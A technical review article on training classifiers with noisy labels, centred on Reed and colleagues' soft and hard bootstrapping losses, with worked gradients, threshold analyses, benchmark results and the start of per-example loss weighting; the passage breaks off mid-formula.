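# Bootstrapping losses and self-correcting methods for training on noisy labels

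## Wrong labels and why networks memorize them

Learning with noisy labels means training a model on data in which some of the labels are wrong. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It needs so many labelled examples that the labels usually come from paid crowd workers, search engines, or the text next to an image on a website, rather than from careful experts. Clothing1M, a standard dataset in the field, holds a million product photos from shopping sites, with labels derived from the sellers' descriptions. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues, 2018) cites an accuracy of 61.54% for those labels. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) gives lower estimated error rates for two other datasets, about 20% for WebVision (web images in 1,000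 classes) and about 8% for ANIMAL-10N (images of easily confused animals).

Some remedies let the network rely partly on its own predictions, by blending them with the labels, replacing the labels with them, or using them to decide which examples to trust. In 2023 OpenAI used a closely related method to train strong language models on labels from weaker ones. All these methods assume that a network can be right where its training labels are wrong, which is possible because of the order in which networks learn things.

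### The task and the loss

Each training input comes with a given label and has a true class that the training procedure never sees. Some given labels are wrong, meaning they differ from the true class, and nobody knows how many or which ones. The aim is to train a classifier that predicts the true class of new inputs, so researchers score it on a test set with correct labels.

A classification network produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits zₖ into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which sum to one. During training, the loss pushes these probabilities towards a target distribution t, which can be one-hot, with all its weight on a single class, or a soft label, with its weight spread over several. The standard loss is cross-entropy, L = −Σₖ tₖ log pₖ. For a fixed target, its gradient with respect to the logits is the prediction minus the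 target, ∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ.

Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the network currently gives probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Three different targets have these effects:

| Target (cat, dog, truck) | Loss | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot "cat": (1, 0, 0) | 0.36 | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| One-hot "dog": (0, 1, 0) | 1.61 | (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) |
| Soft label: (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.86 | (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) |

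Training moves the logits against the gradient. The wrong label "dog" therefore raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit, and it pushes harder than the correct label does in the other direction. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) traces this to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, where p is the probability the network gives to the label. Here the factor is 5 for "dog" and about 1.4 for "cat". This is useful with clean data because hard examples have the most influence on training, but with noisy data the hard examples include mislabelled ones.

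Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that label errors affect the network only through this difference between prediction and target. Methods that change the target or drop the example act directly on this difference.

### Three kinds of label noise

The damage wrong labels do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Researchers describe the pattern with a transition matrix, a table of the probability that an example of each true class receives each label.

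Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly. With K classes and an error rate ε, the true class keeps its label with probability 1 − ε, and each other class receives ε/(K − 1). For three classes and an error rate of 30%:

| True class | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Reported noise rates are not always comparable. Some experimenters draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one, so "50% noise" on ten classes makes only 45% of the labels wrong. Others exclude the true class, so half the labels are wrong.

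Asymmetric noise confines the errors to particular similar classes:

| True class | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Truck | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The common test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The usual recipe for asymmetric noise relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels.

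With instance-dependent noise the probability of an error varies from one example to the next, so the rows of the table stand for images instead of classes. The numbers here are only an illustration:

| Image | Given "cat" | Given "dog" | Given "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a cat | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Blurred photo of a cat | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

If half the cats are sharp and half are blurred, the averages are 0.70 and 0.30, the same as the cat row of the asymmetric table. A class-level table is therefore the same in both situations, even though most blurred cats are mislabeled in the second.

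In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the error rate to 9.03%. Choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one produced a deliberately noisy version with 40.21% errors. Averaged by class, the mistakes resembled a mixture of symmetric and asymmetric noise, with trucks and automobiles mistaken for each other in roughly 25–30% of cases. But statistical tests showed that the errors also depended on the individual image.

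Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, collected about 800,000 human judgements on 212,588 images, most of them from image search. They found that the wrongly labelled images often showed something outside the list of classes, so no label from the list can be correct for them.

### Networks can fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. The labels no longer had any connection with the pictures, but a small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy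 was 85.75%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels.

Regularizers, the standard techniques against overfitting, did not reliably prevent memorization. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels when trained with regularizers, but a smaller CIFAR-10 network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when trained with a penalty on large weights.

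In the runs more relevant here, Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, and their final test error rose steadily with the noise. Fitting the wrong labels of individual training examples is called memorization. A network that has memorized all the wrong labels agrees with every given label, so its predictions on the training set no longer help to find the errors. It is still a puzzle for learning theory why the same networks do so well on correctly labelled data despite this capacity to memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is about this puzzle.

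### They learn the pattern before the errors

Self-correction depends on networks fitting correct labels faster than wrong ones, which they do, at least when the errors are random. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When some labels were random, accuracy on held-out data peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the noise.

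Arpit and colleagues found further evidence for this in a second experiment, training a network from 100 different random starting points for one pass through the data each time. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, as expected if only some examples fit a shared pattern. With random labels, the differences between examples were much smaller. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, was the most effective regularizer they tried at slowing memorization without hurting accuracy on real data.

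Liu and colleagues looked directly at the mislabelled examples, after flipping 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Early in training the network predicted the true class for many of them, against the very labels it was training on. Later it switched to the wrong labels. For a training set with 40% wrong labels, the course of events is roughly this:

| | Start | Around the peak | End of training |
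|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled examples | Near chance | Mostly right | Fitted |
| Wrongly labelled examples | Near chance | Many predicted as their true class | Predicted as their wrong label |
| Agreement with given labels | Low | Around 60% | Near 100% |
| Test accuracy | Low | Highest | Lower |

The third row shows why the peak is hard to spot from the training data alone. A network that predicted every true class correctly would match only 60% of the given labels, so further training can still lower the training loss while making the classifier worse.

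A network learns the general pattern before it memorizes wrong labels because the correct labels, being more numerous, pull harder at first. Suppose a network with only two classes trains on 100 pictures of cats, 60 labeled "cat" and 40 labeled "dog". At the start it gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every example pulls with the same strength, and the totals are 60 × 0.5 = 30 for the correct labels and 40 × 0.5 = 20 for the wrong ones. As the probability of "cat" rises, the correct examples pull less and the wrong ones more, until the totals balance at a probability of 0.6, with 24 on each side. A network that could use only the features common to all cats would stop there, and it would still rank "cat" first for all 100 pictures. A large network can also use features peculiar to single pictures, such as an odd background, to lower the loss further by fitting each wrong label separately.

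Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier, so the effect does not require a deep network. In their setting, the two classes are clouds of points, and the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. If the clouds are tight enough, the classifier first gets better at predicting the true classes of mislabelled points. Meanwhile, correctly labelled examples contribute less to the gradient and mislabelled ones contribute more. Eventually the classifier memorizes all the noisy labels.

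By the same argument, early learning should fail wherever the wrong label is the most common one for a recognizable kind of example. With symmetric noise on ten classes, the true class remains the most common label until 90% of labels are wrong. When errors all go to a single other class, the limit is 50%. The blurred cats above are already past that limit, and a network that learns the simple but false pattern "blurred cats are dogs" will then make predictions that agree with the wrong labels.

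Memorization also depends on the learning rate, the step size of each update. Tanaka and colleagues trained on symmetric noise at two rates. At 0.02, test accuracy rose early and then gradually declined, but at 0.2 it stayed high for all 120 passes through the data. When they lowered the rate in the later part of a longer run, the network fitted the noise.

Most of this evidence comes from synthetic errors. Jiang and colleagues confirmed both basic findings on synthetic labels, but their results on web labels challenge common assumptions. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorize human errors differently from synthetic ones. Early learning therefore seems well established for random errors but less dependable for realistic ones.

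### Remedies, and the older idea of learning from one's own predictions

Two established remedies do not use the network's own predictions as targets. Transition-matrix methods multiply the predicted probabilities by an estimate of the confusion table before comparing them with the given label. The table is hard to estimate, and Zhang and Sabuncu argue that even the correct one may not stop a large network from fitting every label. Robust losses reduce the influence of examples whose labels disagree with the network's predictions. Mean absolute error removes the 1/p factor entirely but makes learning very slow. The generalized cross-entropy that Zhang and Sabuncu propose lies between mean absolute error and ordinary cross-entropy.

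Training a model on its own output, or self-training, is older than deep learning. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, used it to tell apart the senses of words such as "plant". He automatically labelled about 2% of 7,538 occurrences using the neighbouring words "life" and "manufacturing". He then trained a classifier on these, added the other occurrences it classified confidently to the training set, and repeated the process. Across twelve words, this reached 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand labels, though it had the help of an extra rule that a word tends to keep one sense within a document. An example lost its label if the classifier's confidence in it later fell below the threshold, which corrected many early mistakes. But some strong clues could become entrenched for the wrong sense, so Yarowsky varied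 the threshold at random to dislodge them. Later work uses the term confirmation bias for this problem, in which a model reinforces its mistakes by training on its own predictions.

Entropy minimization puts a similar idea into the loss. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, measures how undecided a prediction is. It is zero for complete certainty and about 1.10 for an even split over three classes. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, by Grandvalet and Bengio, added the entropy of predictions on unlabelled examples to the training objective, with an adjustable weight, and showed that self-training corresponds to a weight of one. The term rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is correct, so they justified it by assuming that classes form well-separated groups. In their simulations the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, with most of the gain where the classes overlapped little.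 When they made the labels independent of the groups, cross-validation set the weight close to zero and the method did no harm.

The simplest variant for deep networks is the pseudo-label, a model's prediction used as a training target. *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) used the class with the highest predicted probability as the target for each unlabelled image, and recomputed it at every update. Because early predictions are poor, the weight on these targets was zero for the first 100 passes and then rose slowly. With 100 labelled MNIST digits, the test error fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. According to *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024), Lee's method was the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for vision.

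In all three cases the experimenter knows which examples have no label and can leave the trusted labels unchanged. With noisy labels, every example has a label and any label may be wrong, so a method must also determine how much weight to give each one. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) gave the simplest answer, which is to combine the given label and the network's prediction in the same fixed proportions for every example. They took the name "bootstrapping" partly from Yarowsky's work.

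## Mixing the given label with the model's own prediction

Bootstrapping changes only the target in the cross-entropy loss. Reed and colleagues reasoned that when a network has learned from many similar pictures, its prediction gives some reason to doubt one odd label that contradicts it. Mixing that prediction into the target reduces the damage from a wrong label, which improves the network and makes its later predictions a better basis for doubting labels. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent". How much the prediction can offset a wrong label depends on its weight in the target, and the weights they used were small.

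### The soft and hard losses

Let yₖ be the given label in one-hot form, pₖ the network's predicted probabilities, and α the own-prediction weight. Soft bootstrapping mixes in the probabilities themselves:

L_soft = −Σₖ [(1 − α) yₖ + α pₖ] log pₖ

Hard bootstrapping first turns the prediction into a one-hot vector rₖ for the class the network currently ranks first:

L_hard = −Σₖ [(1 − α) yₖ + α rₖ] log pₖ

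In both cases, α = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. Reed and colleagues write the formulas with β = 1 − α, the weight on the given label, so their β = 0.8 corresponds to α = 0.2.

Both losses appear in their paper without the leading minus sign. Minimizing them as printed would push the probability of the target classes towards zero. The omission is clearly a mistake, since the other losses in the paper have the sign, and Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) include it when they restate the hard loss in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*.

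Reed and colleagues describe the procedure as similar to expectation–maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting models with hidden quantities. EM alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and refitting the model to those estimates. Here the hidden quantity is the true class. For each small batch of examples, the algorithm does two things:

1. It computes the targets from the given labels and the current predictions (the "E-step").
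2. It updates the network so that it predicts those targets slightly better (the "M-step").

Bootstrapping only loosely resembles EM, because EM would calculate the mixture from a model of how labels go wrong. Suppose the network predicts (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for three classes, the given label is class 1, and 40% of labels are wrong with symmetric noise. The given label then has probability 0.6 if the true class is class 1 and 0.2 if it is either of the others. Multiplying the predictions by these likelihoods and rescaling gives a target of (0.25, 0.58, 0.17), which still ranks class 2 first. Hard bootstrapping with α = 0.2 gives a target of (0.8, 0.2, 0), regardless of the noise rate or how confident the network is in its top prediction.

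Soft and hard bootstrapping correspond to different values of a temperature T. Reed and colleagues multiply the logits by T before applying the softmax, and use the result as the prediction in the target. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives soft bootstrapping. Larger values sharpen them. At T = 2, for example, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) becomes about (0.02, 0.91, 0.07). As T goes to infinity, all the weight moves to the top class, which gives hard bootstrapping. Most other papers divide the logits by the temperature, so their low temperatures correspond to high T here. Reed and colleagues tried only T = 1 and the infinite limit, and suggested that values in between might be worth exploring.

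### One example under four losses

This example uses the same prediction, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), with class 1 as the given label, so the prediction favors class 2 over the label. The table shows the target and the gradient on the logits for plain cross-entropy, for the two weights that Reed and colleagues preferred on handwritten digits, and for a much larger weight of 0.75, the highest that OpenAI used in its 2023 method. The gradients treat the target as a constant.

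| Loss | Target | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.9, 0.7, 0.2) |
| Hard, α = 0.2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (−0.7, 0.5, 0.2) |
| Soft, α = 0.05 | (0.955, 0.035, 0.01) | (−0.855, 0.665, 0.19) |
| Hard, α = 0.75 | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (−0.15, −0.05, 0.2) |

Under the first three losses, training raises class 1 and lowers class 2, so the network moves towards the label it disagrees with. Hard bootstrapping at 0.2 weakens the push on class 1 by about a fifth, and soft bootstrapping at 0.05 weakens it by a twentieth. In the last row, training instead raises both class 1 and, slightly, class 2 at the expense of class 3, and the network can settle at a prediction of (0.25, 0.75, 0), where class 2 is still the most likely class.

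### Soft bootstrapping as an entropy penalty

The soft loss splits into two familiar parts when the bracket is multiplied out:

L_soft = (1 − α) × (−Σₖ yₖ log pₖ) + α × (−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy with the given label, scaled down. The second is α times the entropy of the prediction, so the loss penalizes uncertain predictions. Reed and colleagues point out this equivalence and connect it to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization. But here the penalty applies to every example, not only unlabelled ones, including examples whose label contradicts the prediction.

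*ProSelfLC* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2022) uses the same identity to compare bootstrapping with two common regularizers that instead discourage confident predictions. Label smoothing mixes the given label with a uniform distribution over all classes, and a confidence penalty subtracts from the loss the entropy term that bootstrapping adds. Neither contains any information about which other class might be right.

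The identity has a catch. It holds as an equation between losses, but training uses gradients, and the prediction now appears twice in the loss, once inside the logarithm and once inside the target. A programmer can let the gradient flow through both places or can treat the target as a constant, which is known as stopping the gradient. With the gradient stopped, the usual rule of prediction minus target gives

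pₖ − [(1 − α) yₖ + α pₖ] = (1 − α)(pₖ − yₖ)

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 1 − α, which is why the third row of the table above is exactly 0.95 times the first. The network's own prediction has cancelled out, and every example is scaled equally, so soft bootstrapping with a stopped gradient amounts to training on the given labels with a slightly smaller step. If the training also uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights, that penalty becomes relatively stronger.

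This remains true even when the target gives the highest probability to the class the network predicts. With α = 0.8, the target in the example is (0.28, 0.56, 0.16), which ranks class 2 first. But the network already gives class 2 a higher probability, 0.7, so moving towards the target lowers that probability instead of reinforcing the prediction.

If the gradient does flow through the target, the entropy term adds −α pₖ (log pₖ + H) to it, where H is the entropy of the prediction. In the example with α = 0.05, the full gradient is (−0.847, 0.649, 0.198) instead of (−0.855, 0.665, 0.19). The added term pushes in the right direction but is very small. Hard bootstrapping avoids this ambiguity because a tiny change in the logits does not change which class comes first, so no gradient passes through rₖ.

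Reed and colleagues do not state whether they treated the soft loss's targets as constants or let the gradient flow through them. Their description of generating new targets for each batch suggests constants, as does the EM reading, but the loss is equivalent to entropy minimization only if the gradient flows. Anyone reimplementing the soft loss has to make this choice deliberately, because it comes down to a single line of code and, with constant targets, the method only shrinks the step.

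### When the network keeps disagreeing

The calculation below finds how large α must be for a network's prediction to keep disagreeing with a wrong label until the end of training. It does not come from Reed and colleagues' paper or the later ones discussed here. It assumes that the network can fit each training example's target separately, which the random-label experiments suggest is realistic for large networks, and it follows a single example until its prediction stops changing.

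Hard bootstrapping keeps the network from memorizing a wrong label only if α, the weight on the network's own prediction, is above 0.5, regardless of the number of classes. Suppose a dog is mislabeled "cat" and the network ranks "dog" first. The target is then 1 − α for cat and α for dog, and a network that fits it ends up predicting those probabilities. Dog stays first only if α is greater than 1 − α. With a smaller α, cat overtakes dog as the network approaches the target. The network's top class then matches the given label, so the loss becomes plain cross-entropy with the wrong label, and the network memorizes it.

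In soft bootstrapping with a stopped gradient, every update moves the model's prediction towards the given label for any α below 1, so the method never preserves a disagreement between the two.

With the gradient flowing, the entropy term can hold the label off, but only at a high weight. Take two classes, let u be the probability of the class that the network prefers to the given label, and let s = log(u / (1 − u)) be the difference between the two logits. The gradient of the loss with respect to s is

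(1 − α) u − α u (1 − u) s

The first term comes from the given label and pushes s down. The second comes from the entropy and pushes s up. The entropy wins when

(1 − u) s > (1 − α) / α

The left side is zero when the network is undecided, since s is then zero. It also approaches zero when the network is nearly certain, since 1 − u then shrinks faster than s grows. It peaks in between at about 0.278, where u is about 0.78. The condition can therefore be met only if (1 − α)/α is below about 0.278, which means α must be above roughly 0.78.

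Even then, the network keeps disagreeing with the given label only if it is confident enough when bootstrapping begins. At α = 0.8, u must start above about 0.69, and it then settles at about 0.87. If u starts lower, the prediction moves back toward the given label. At α = 0.9, u needs to start above only 0.56, and it settles at 0.97.

| Version | α needed for lasting disagreement | Best α on MNIST, Reed and colleagues |
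|---|---|---|
| Hard | Above 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Soft, gradient flows through the target | Above about 0.78 (two classes) | 0.05, if this version |
| Soft, gradient stopped | No value below 1 is enough | 0.05, if this version |

The weights in the last column are far below the thresholds, so in a network that can memorize everything they should delay memorization without preventing it. Raising α so that the weight exceeds the threshold preserves the network's prediction wherever it disagrees with the label, including where the label is right. If the network classifies a correctly labelled cat as a dog when bootstrapping starts, it can then keep doing so, which is a form of confirmation bias. The example's own label can no longer correct the mistake, although what the network learns from other examples may still do so.

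Giving the model's own prediction a small weight can still help a network that cannot memorize each example. With 40 of 100 cat pictures labelled "dog", the limited network in the previous section settled at a probability of 0.6 for cat. Hard bootstrapping with α = 0.2 moves a fifth of the weight on the 40 wrong labels to cat, which raises the probability to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Soft bootstrapping with α = 0.05 gives 0.605 if the gradient flows through the target and exactly 0.6 if it does not. By this calculation, hard bootstrapping should have a noticeably larger effect than soft at the weights Reed and colleagues chose, as they found on digits and faces.

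### Starting from an ordinarily trained network

In their experiments on digits and faces, Reed and colleagues first trained a network on the given labels, then switched to the bootstrapping loss and continued training all the layers. They compare this initial training to the seed clues in Yarowsky's word-sense method. Training with bootstrapping from scratch was also possible, but starting from a trained network let them use a larger β, which puts less weight on the network's own prediction, and reach a good result faster.

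At the start of training, a network with random weights arbitrarily ranks some class first for each picture, and hard bootstrapping would immediately put a share α of the target on that class. With α above 0.5, this could keep the network at its first guesses. A period of ordinary training makes the predictions somewhat informative before the loss begins to use them.

Ordinary training must last long enough for the network to learn the general pattern, but it must end before the network memorizes the wrong labels, unless the network is too constrained to do so. Once the network has memorized them, the hard target is identical to the given label, and switching to bootstrapping changes nothing. Reed and colleagues do not report how long they trained the starting network or how they decided when to stop.

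### Handwritten digits, and a rival that models the noise

In the first test, Reed and colleagues fixed one random permutation of the ten MNIST digit labels and applied it to each training example's label with a probability that they varied. Every mislabeled example of a given digit therefore has the same wrong label, so the 50% limit on early learning applies. The network was small by later standards, with two hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, and was trained with light weight decay.

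Hard bootstrapping did best with β = 0.8 and soft bootstrapping with β = 0.95. The hard version was much more accurate than the baseline under label corruption. The soft version helped somewhat when the noise was high but was only slightly better than the baseline overall.

They also tested a third method, which does not mix labels and predictions at all. It treats the true class as a hidden layer between the image and the label, and works in three steps:

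1. The network predicts probabilities for the true class from the image.
2. A transition matrix, learned along with the network, converts these into probabilities for the given label. The table starts out with every class mapped to itself.
3. A second set of connections tries to reconstruct the image from the predicted true class, and the loss adds the squared reconstruction error to the usual cross-entropy on the given label.

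Without the last step, nothing would make the hidden classes correspond to real digits, and the network could use them in any way that helped it predict the noisy labels. Because a class has to carry enough information to redraw the picture roughly, images that look alike tend to end up in the same class, even when their labels differ. The paper also uses β for the weight on the reconstruction error (0.005 on MNIST), but this β is separate from the mixing weight.

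The reconstruction method was the most accurate of the three on MNIST, with hard bootstrapping close behind. Reconstruction also recovered the pattern of the noise, which is useful information that bootstrapping does not provide. After training with 40% corrupted labels, its table of label confusions closely reflected the noise permutation. However, reconstructing a digit from its class alone is much easier than reconstructing a photograph of a street, and the table becomes unwieldy when the output is a set of objects at many locations. Hard bootstrapping needs neither a reconstruction nor a table, and takes only a small change to an existing loss. Reed and colleagues used only the two bootstrapping versions for their detection experiments.

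### Facial expressions

The Toronto Faces Database has 112,234 images of faces, of which 4,178 are labeled with one of seven emotions. Because these labels are subjective, Reed and colleagues did not add artificial noise to them. They extracted 3,200 numerical features from each image, trained a network with two hidden layers on those features, and then continued training it with each of their losses.

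| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.3 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 85.6 |
| Hard bootstrapping | 86.8 |
| Reconstruction | 86.8 |

The best earlier result the paper lists is 85.4%. Hard bootstrapping removed about a tenth of the baseline's errors. The soft version gained 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much without repeated runs, and the paper reports none. The reconstruction method learned a plausible table of confusions, with weight between pairs such as "afraid" and "surprised" that people also mix up.

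It is less clear that bootstrapping helped here by correcting wrong labels, because nobody knows which emotion labels were wrong, or whether a label can be called wrong when reasonable people disagree about the face. The gain might equally have come from giving ambiguous faces softer targets.

### Missing labels in object detection

The largest improvement was on a problem where labels are more often missing than wrong. An object detector has to find every person in a photograph, but annotators often mark only some of them. Training treats each unmarked person as background, so the loss heavily penalizes the detector for correctly finding them. To reduce the loss, the detector has to learn some difference between marked and unmarked people, when it should learn to detect both.

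Reed and colleagues worked with MultiBox, a network that proposes boxes around possible objects. For each of a fixed set of locations, it outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1 that an object is there. The hard version of bootstrapping replaces the given label y (1 for a marked object, 0 otherwise) with a target of (1 − α) y + α r, where r is 1 if c is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The soft version uses c itself in place of r. Each location is therefore a separate two-class problem, and the thresholds calculated above apply directly. The paper does not give the α used for detection.

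Only several thousand images in the 2014 ImageNet detection data had people labelled, so they first trained the network to locate objects of all kinds in that data and then fine-tuned it on images of people. They compared bootstrapping with a simpler trick from *Scalable High Quality Object Detection* (Szegedy, Anguelov and colleagues, 2014), a paper by an overlapping group of researchers. The trick leaves the most confident locations in each image, four in this comparison, out of the confidence loss, on the theory that a confident detection without a label is probably an object that the annotators missed.

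Average precision, the main score, summarizes how well a detector avoids false alarms across sensitivity levels. The second column gives the share of people the detector finds when 60% of its detections are correct.

| Training | Average precision (%) | Recall at 60% precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.9 | 14.3 |
| Leave out the top four | 44.1 | 43.4 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 43.6 | 42.8 |
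| Hard bootstrapping | 44.6 | 43.9 |

All three methods performed much better than the baseline and about as well as each other. The bootstrapping losses did better at the high-precision end, and leaving out the top four locations did slightly better at high recall. Leaving out those locations gives the network no new target for them, yet it gained 13.2 points, compared with 13.7 for hard bootstrapping. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from removing false penalties, and learning from the network's own detections may have added little.

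Szegedy and colleagues call their trick hard bootstrapping. Reed and colleagues explain that leaving out a location is the same as using its prediction as its own target, so α is 1 for the top few locations and 0 for all others. This matches the stopped-gradient formula, in which the factor 1 − α is zero when α is 1. Szegedy and colleagues applied their version only to networks that had first trained without it.

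The strong result for soft bootstrapping is some evidence that the gradient was not stopped, which was the ambiguity described earlier. With the gradient stopped, soft bootstrapping would only have scaled down the confidence loss, and that alone seems unlikely to raise average precision by almost 13 points. It is possible, though, because MultiBox adds a separate loss for the position of each box, and scaling one loss changes the balance between the two.

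The gains were much smaller on the full detection task with 200 classes. Reed and colleagues tried hard bootstrapping in each of the system's two stages, a MultiBox network that proposes regions and a second network that classifies them. The score is average precision averaged over the classes.

| Region proposals | Classifier | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 39.8 |
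| Baseline | Hard bootstrapping | 40.0 |
| Hard bootstrapping | Baseline | 40.3 |
| Hard bootstrapping | Hard bootstrapping | 40.3 |

Bootstrapping the proposals produces the whole half-point improvement, and bootstrapping the classifier as well adds nothing. So the benefit is again in the part of the system where missing boxes cause correct predictions to be penalized. Ordinary classification, the task the loss later became known for, gains least.

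### Fixed weights on later benchmarks

Later researchers often used Reed and colleagues' losses as a baseline, with larger networks that can memorize their training sets. Arazo and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. They used the same fixed weights as the MNIST experiments, 0.2 for hard and 0.05 for soft. These are the accuracies at the end of training, with the replacement labels drawn from all ten classes:

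| Labels redrawn at random | Cross-entropy | Soft, α = 0.05 | Hard, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.7 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| 50% | 55.9 | 55.9 | 56.4 |
| 80% | 25.3 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

Neither version differs from cross-entropy by more than about half a point at any noise level. At 50% noise, all three reached 84.8% earlier in training and then lost almost 30 points. The thresholds predict this result for a network that can fit every target.

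Wang and colleagues had more success with the soft loss after tuning it. They sharpened the predictions before mixing them in, which puts the target between soft and hard. The weights they list in their search for the network's own prediction range from 0.125 to 0.5. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, with 40% symmetric noise, the same type of network finished at 47.6% with cross-entropy, 53.9% with soft bootstrapping and 61.1% when the predictions were also sharpened. Sharpening makes the target more confident than the prediction, so it can reinforce the network's choice even if the gradient is stopped.

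This result warrants caution. The researchers chose the settings using a fifth of the training data with trusted labels, which a user with only noisy data would not have. Label smoothing, which doesn't use the network's predictions, beat the unsharpened soft loss, reaching 57.6% at its best setting. The sharpened version also still memorized. At 60% noise it peaked at 54.5% and finished at 45.4%, while cross-entropy peaked at 55.9% and finished at 32.2%. Bootstrapping in this range seems to slow the decline considerably without raising the peak.

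In *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) compared methods at their best point in training, so their figures don't show the decline after that point. With α = 0.2, bootstrapping was worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 at every noise rate they tried, with 79.2% accuracy against 81.3% at 50% noise, for example. It was better by between one and about two points on CIFAR-100, and by up to 1.4 points on a set of skin-lesion images. They also found that the best fixed weight changed with the noise rate, and that α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 behaved quite differently as the noise increased. Reed and colleagues had already suggested changing the weight over the course of training, and later methods gave each example its own weight.

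## Setting the mixture separately for each example

A single α treats every disagreement between the network and a label the same way. Suppose two pictures are labelled "cat". One is a real cat in an odd pose, and the network gives it probabilities of 0.40 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.15 for truck. The other is a mislabelled dog, which gets 0.09, 0.80 and 0.11. Hard bootstrapping with α = 0.2 gives both pictures the target (0.8, 0.2, 0). This takes a fifth of the weight away from the first picture's correct label and leaves four fifths on the second picture's wrong one, which is enough for the network to memorize it. With α = 0.8, both targets would become (0.2, 0.8, 0), which is wrong for the cat.

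If each example has its own weight α, it can be close to 0 where the label is probably right and close to 1 where the label is probably wrong. Arazo and colleagues estimated these weights from the training losses alone. Zhou and colleagues learned them using a small set of trusted labels.

### Reading the weight off the loss

Because networks fit correct labels first, wrongly labelled examples still have higher losses partway through training. The losses then form two overlapping groups, and the position of an example's loss shows which group it probably belongs to. Arazo and colleagues turned this into a training procedure:

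1. Train with ordinary cross-entropy at a high learning rate (0.1) for a warm-up period, which lasts 30 epochs (passes through the data) in the basic version.
2. Run all the training examples through the network and record the cross-entropy of each with its given label. Divide by the largest value, so that every loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Fit a mixture of two beta distributions to these losses.
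4. For each example, calculate the probability that its loss came from the higher group, and use that as its α.
5. Train for one epoch on the bootstrapping loss with these weights, then go back to step 2.

Step 2 always uses the plain cross-entropy with the given label, even though the network is by then training on a different loss.

A beta distribution is a curve on the interval from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. It can form a hump in the middle or pile up against either end. The losses of correctly labelled examples pile up near zero, which a symmetric Gaussian curve fits poorly. The density of the mixture is

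p(ℓ) = λ₁ B(ℓ; a₁, b₁) + λ₂ B(ℓ; a₂, b₂), with B(ℓ; a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a) Γ(b))] ℓᵃ⁻¹ (1 − ℓ)ᵇ⁻¹

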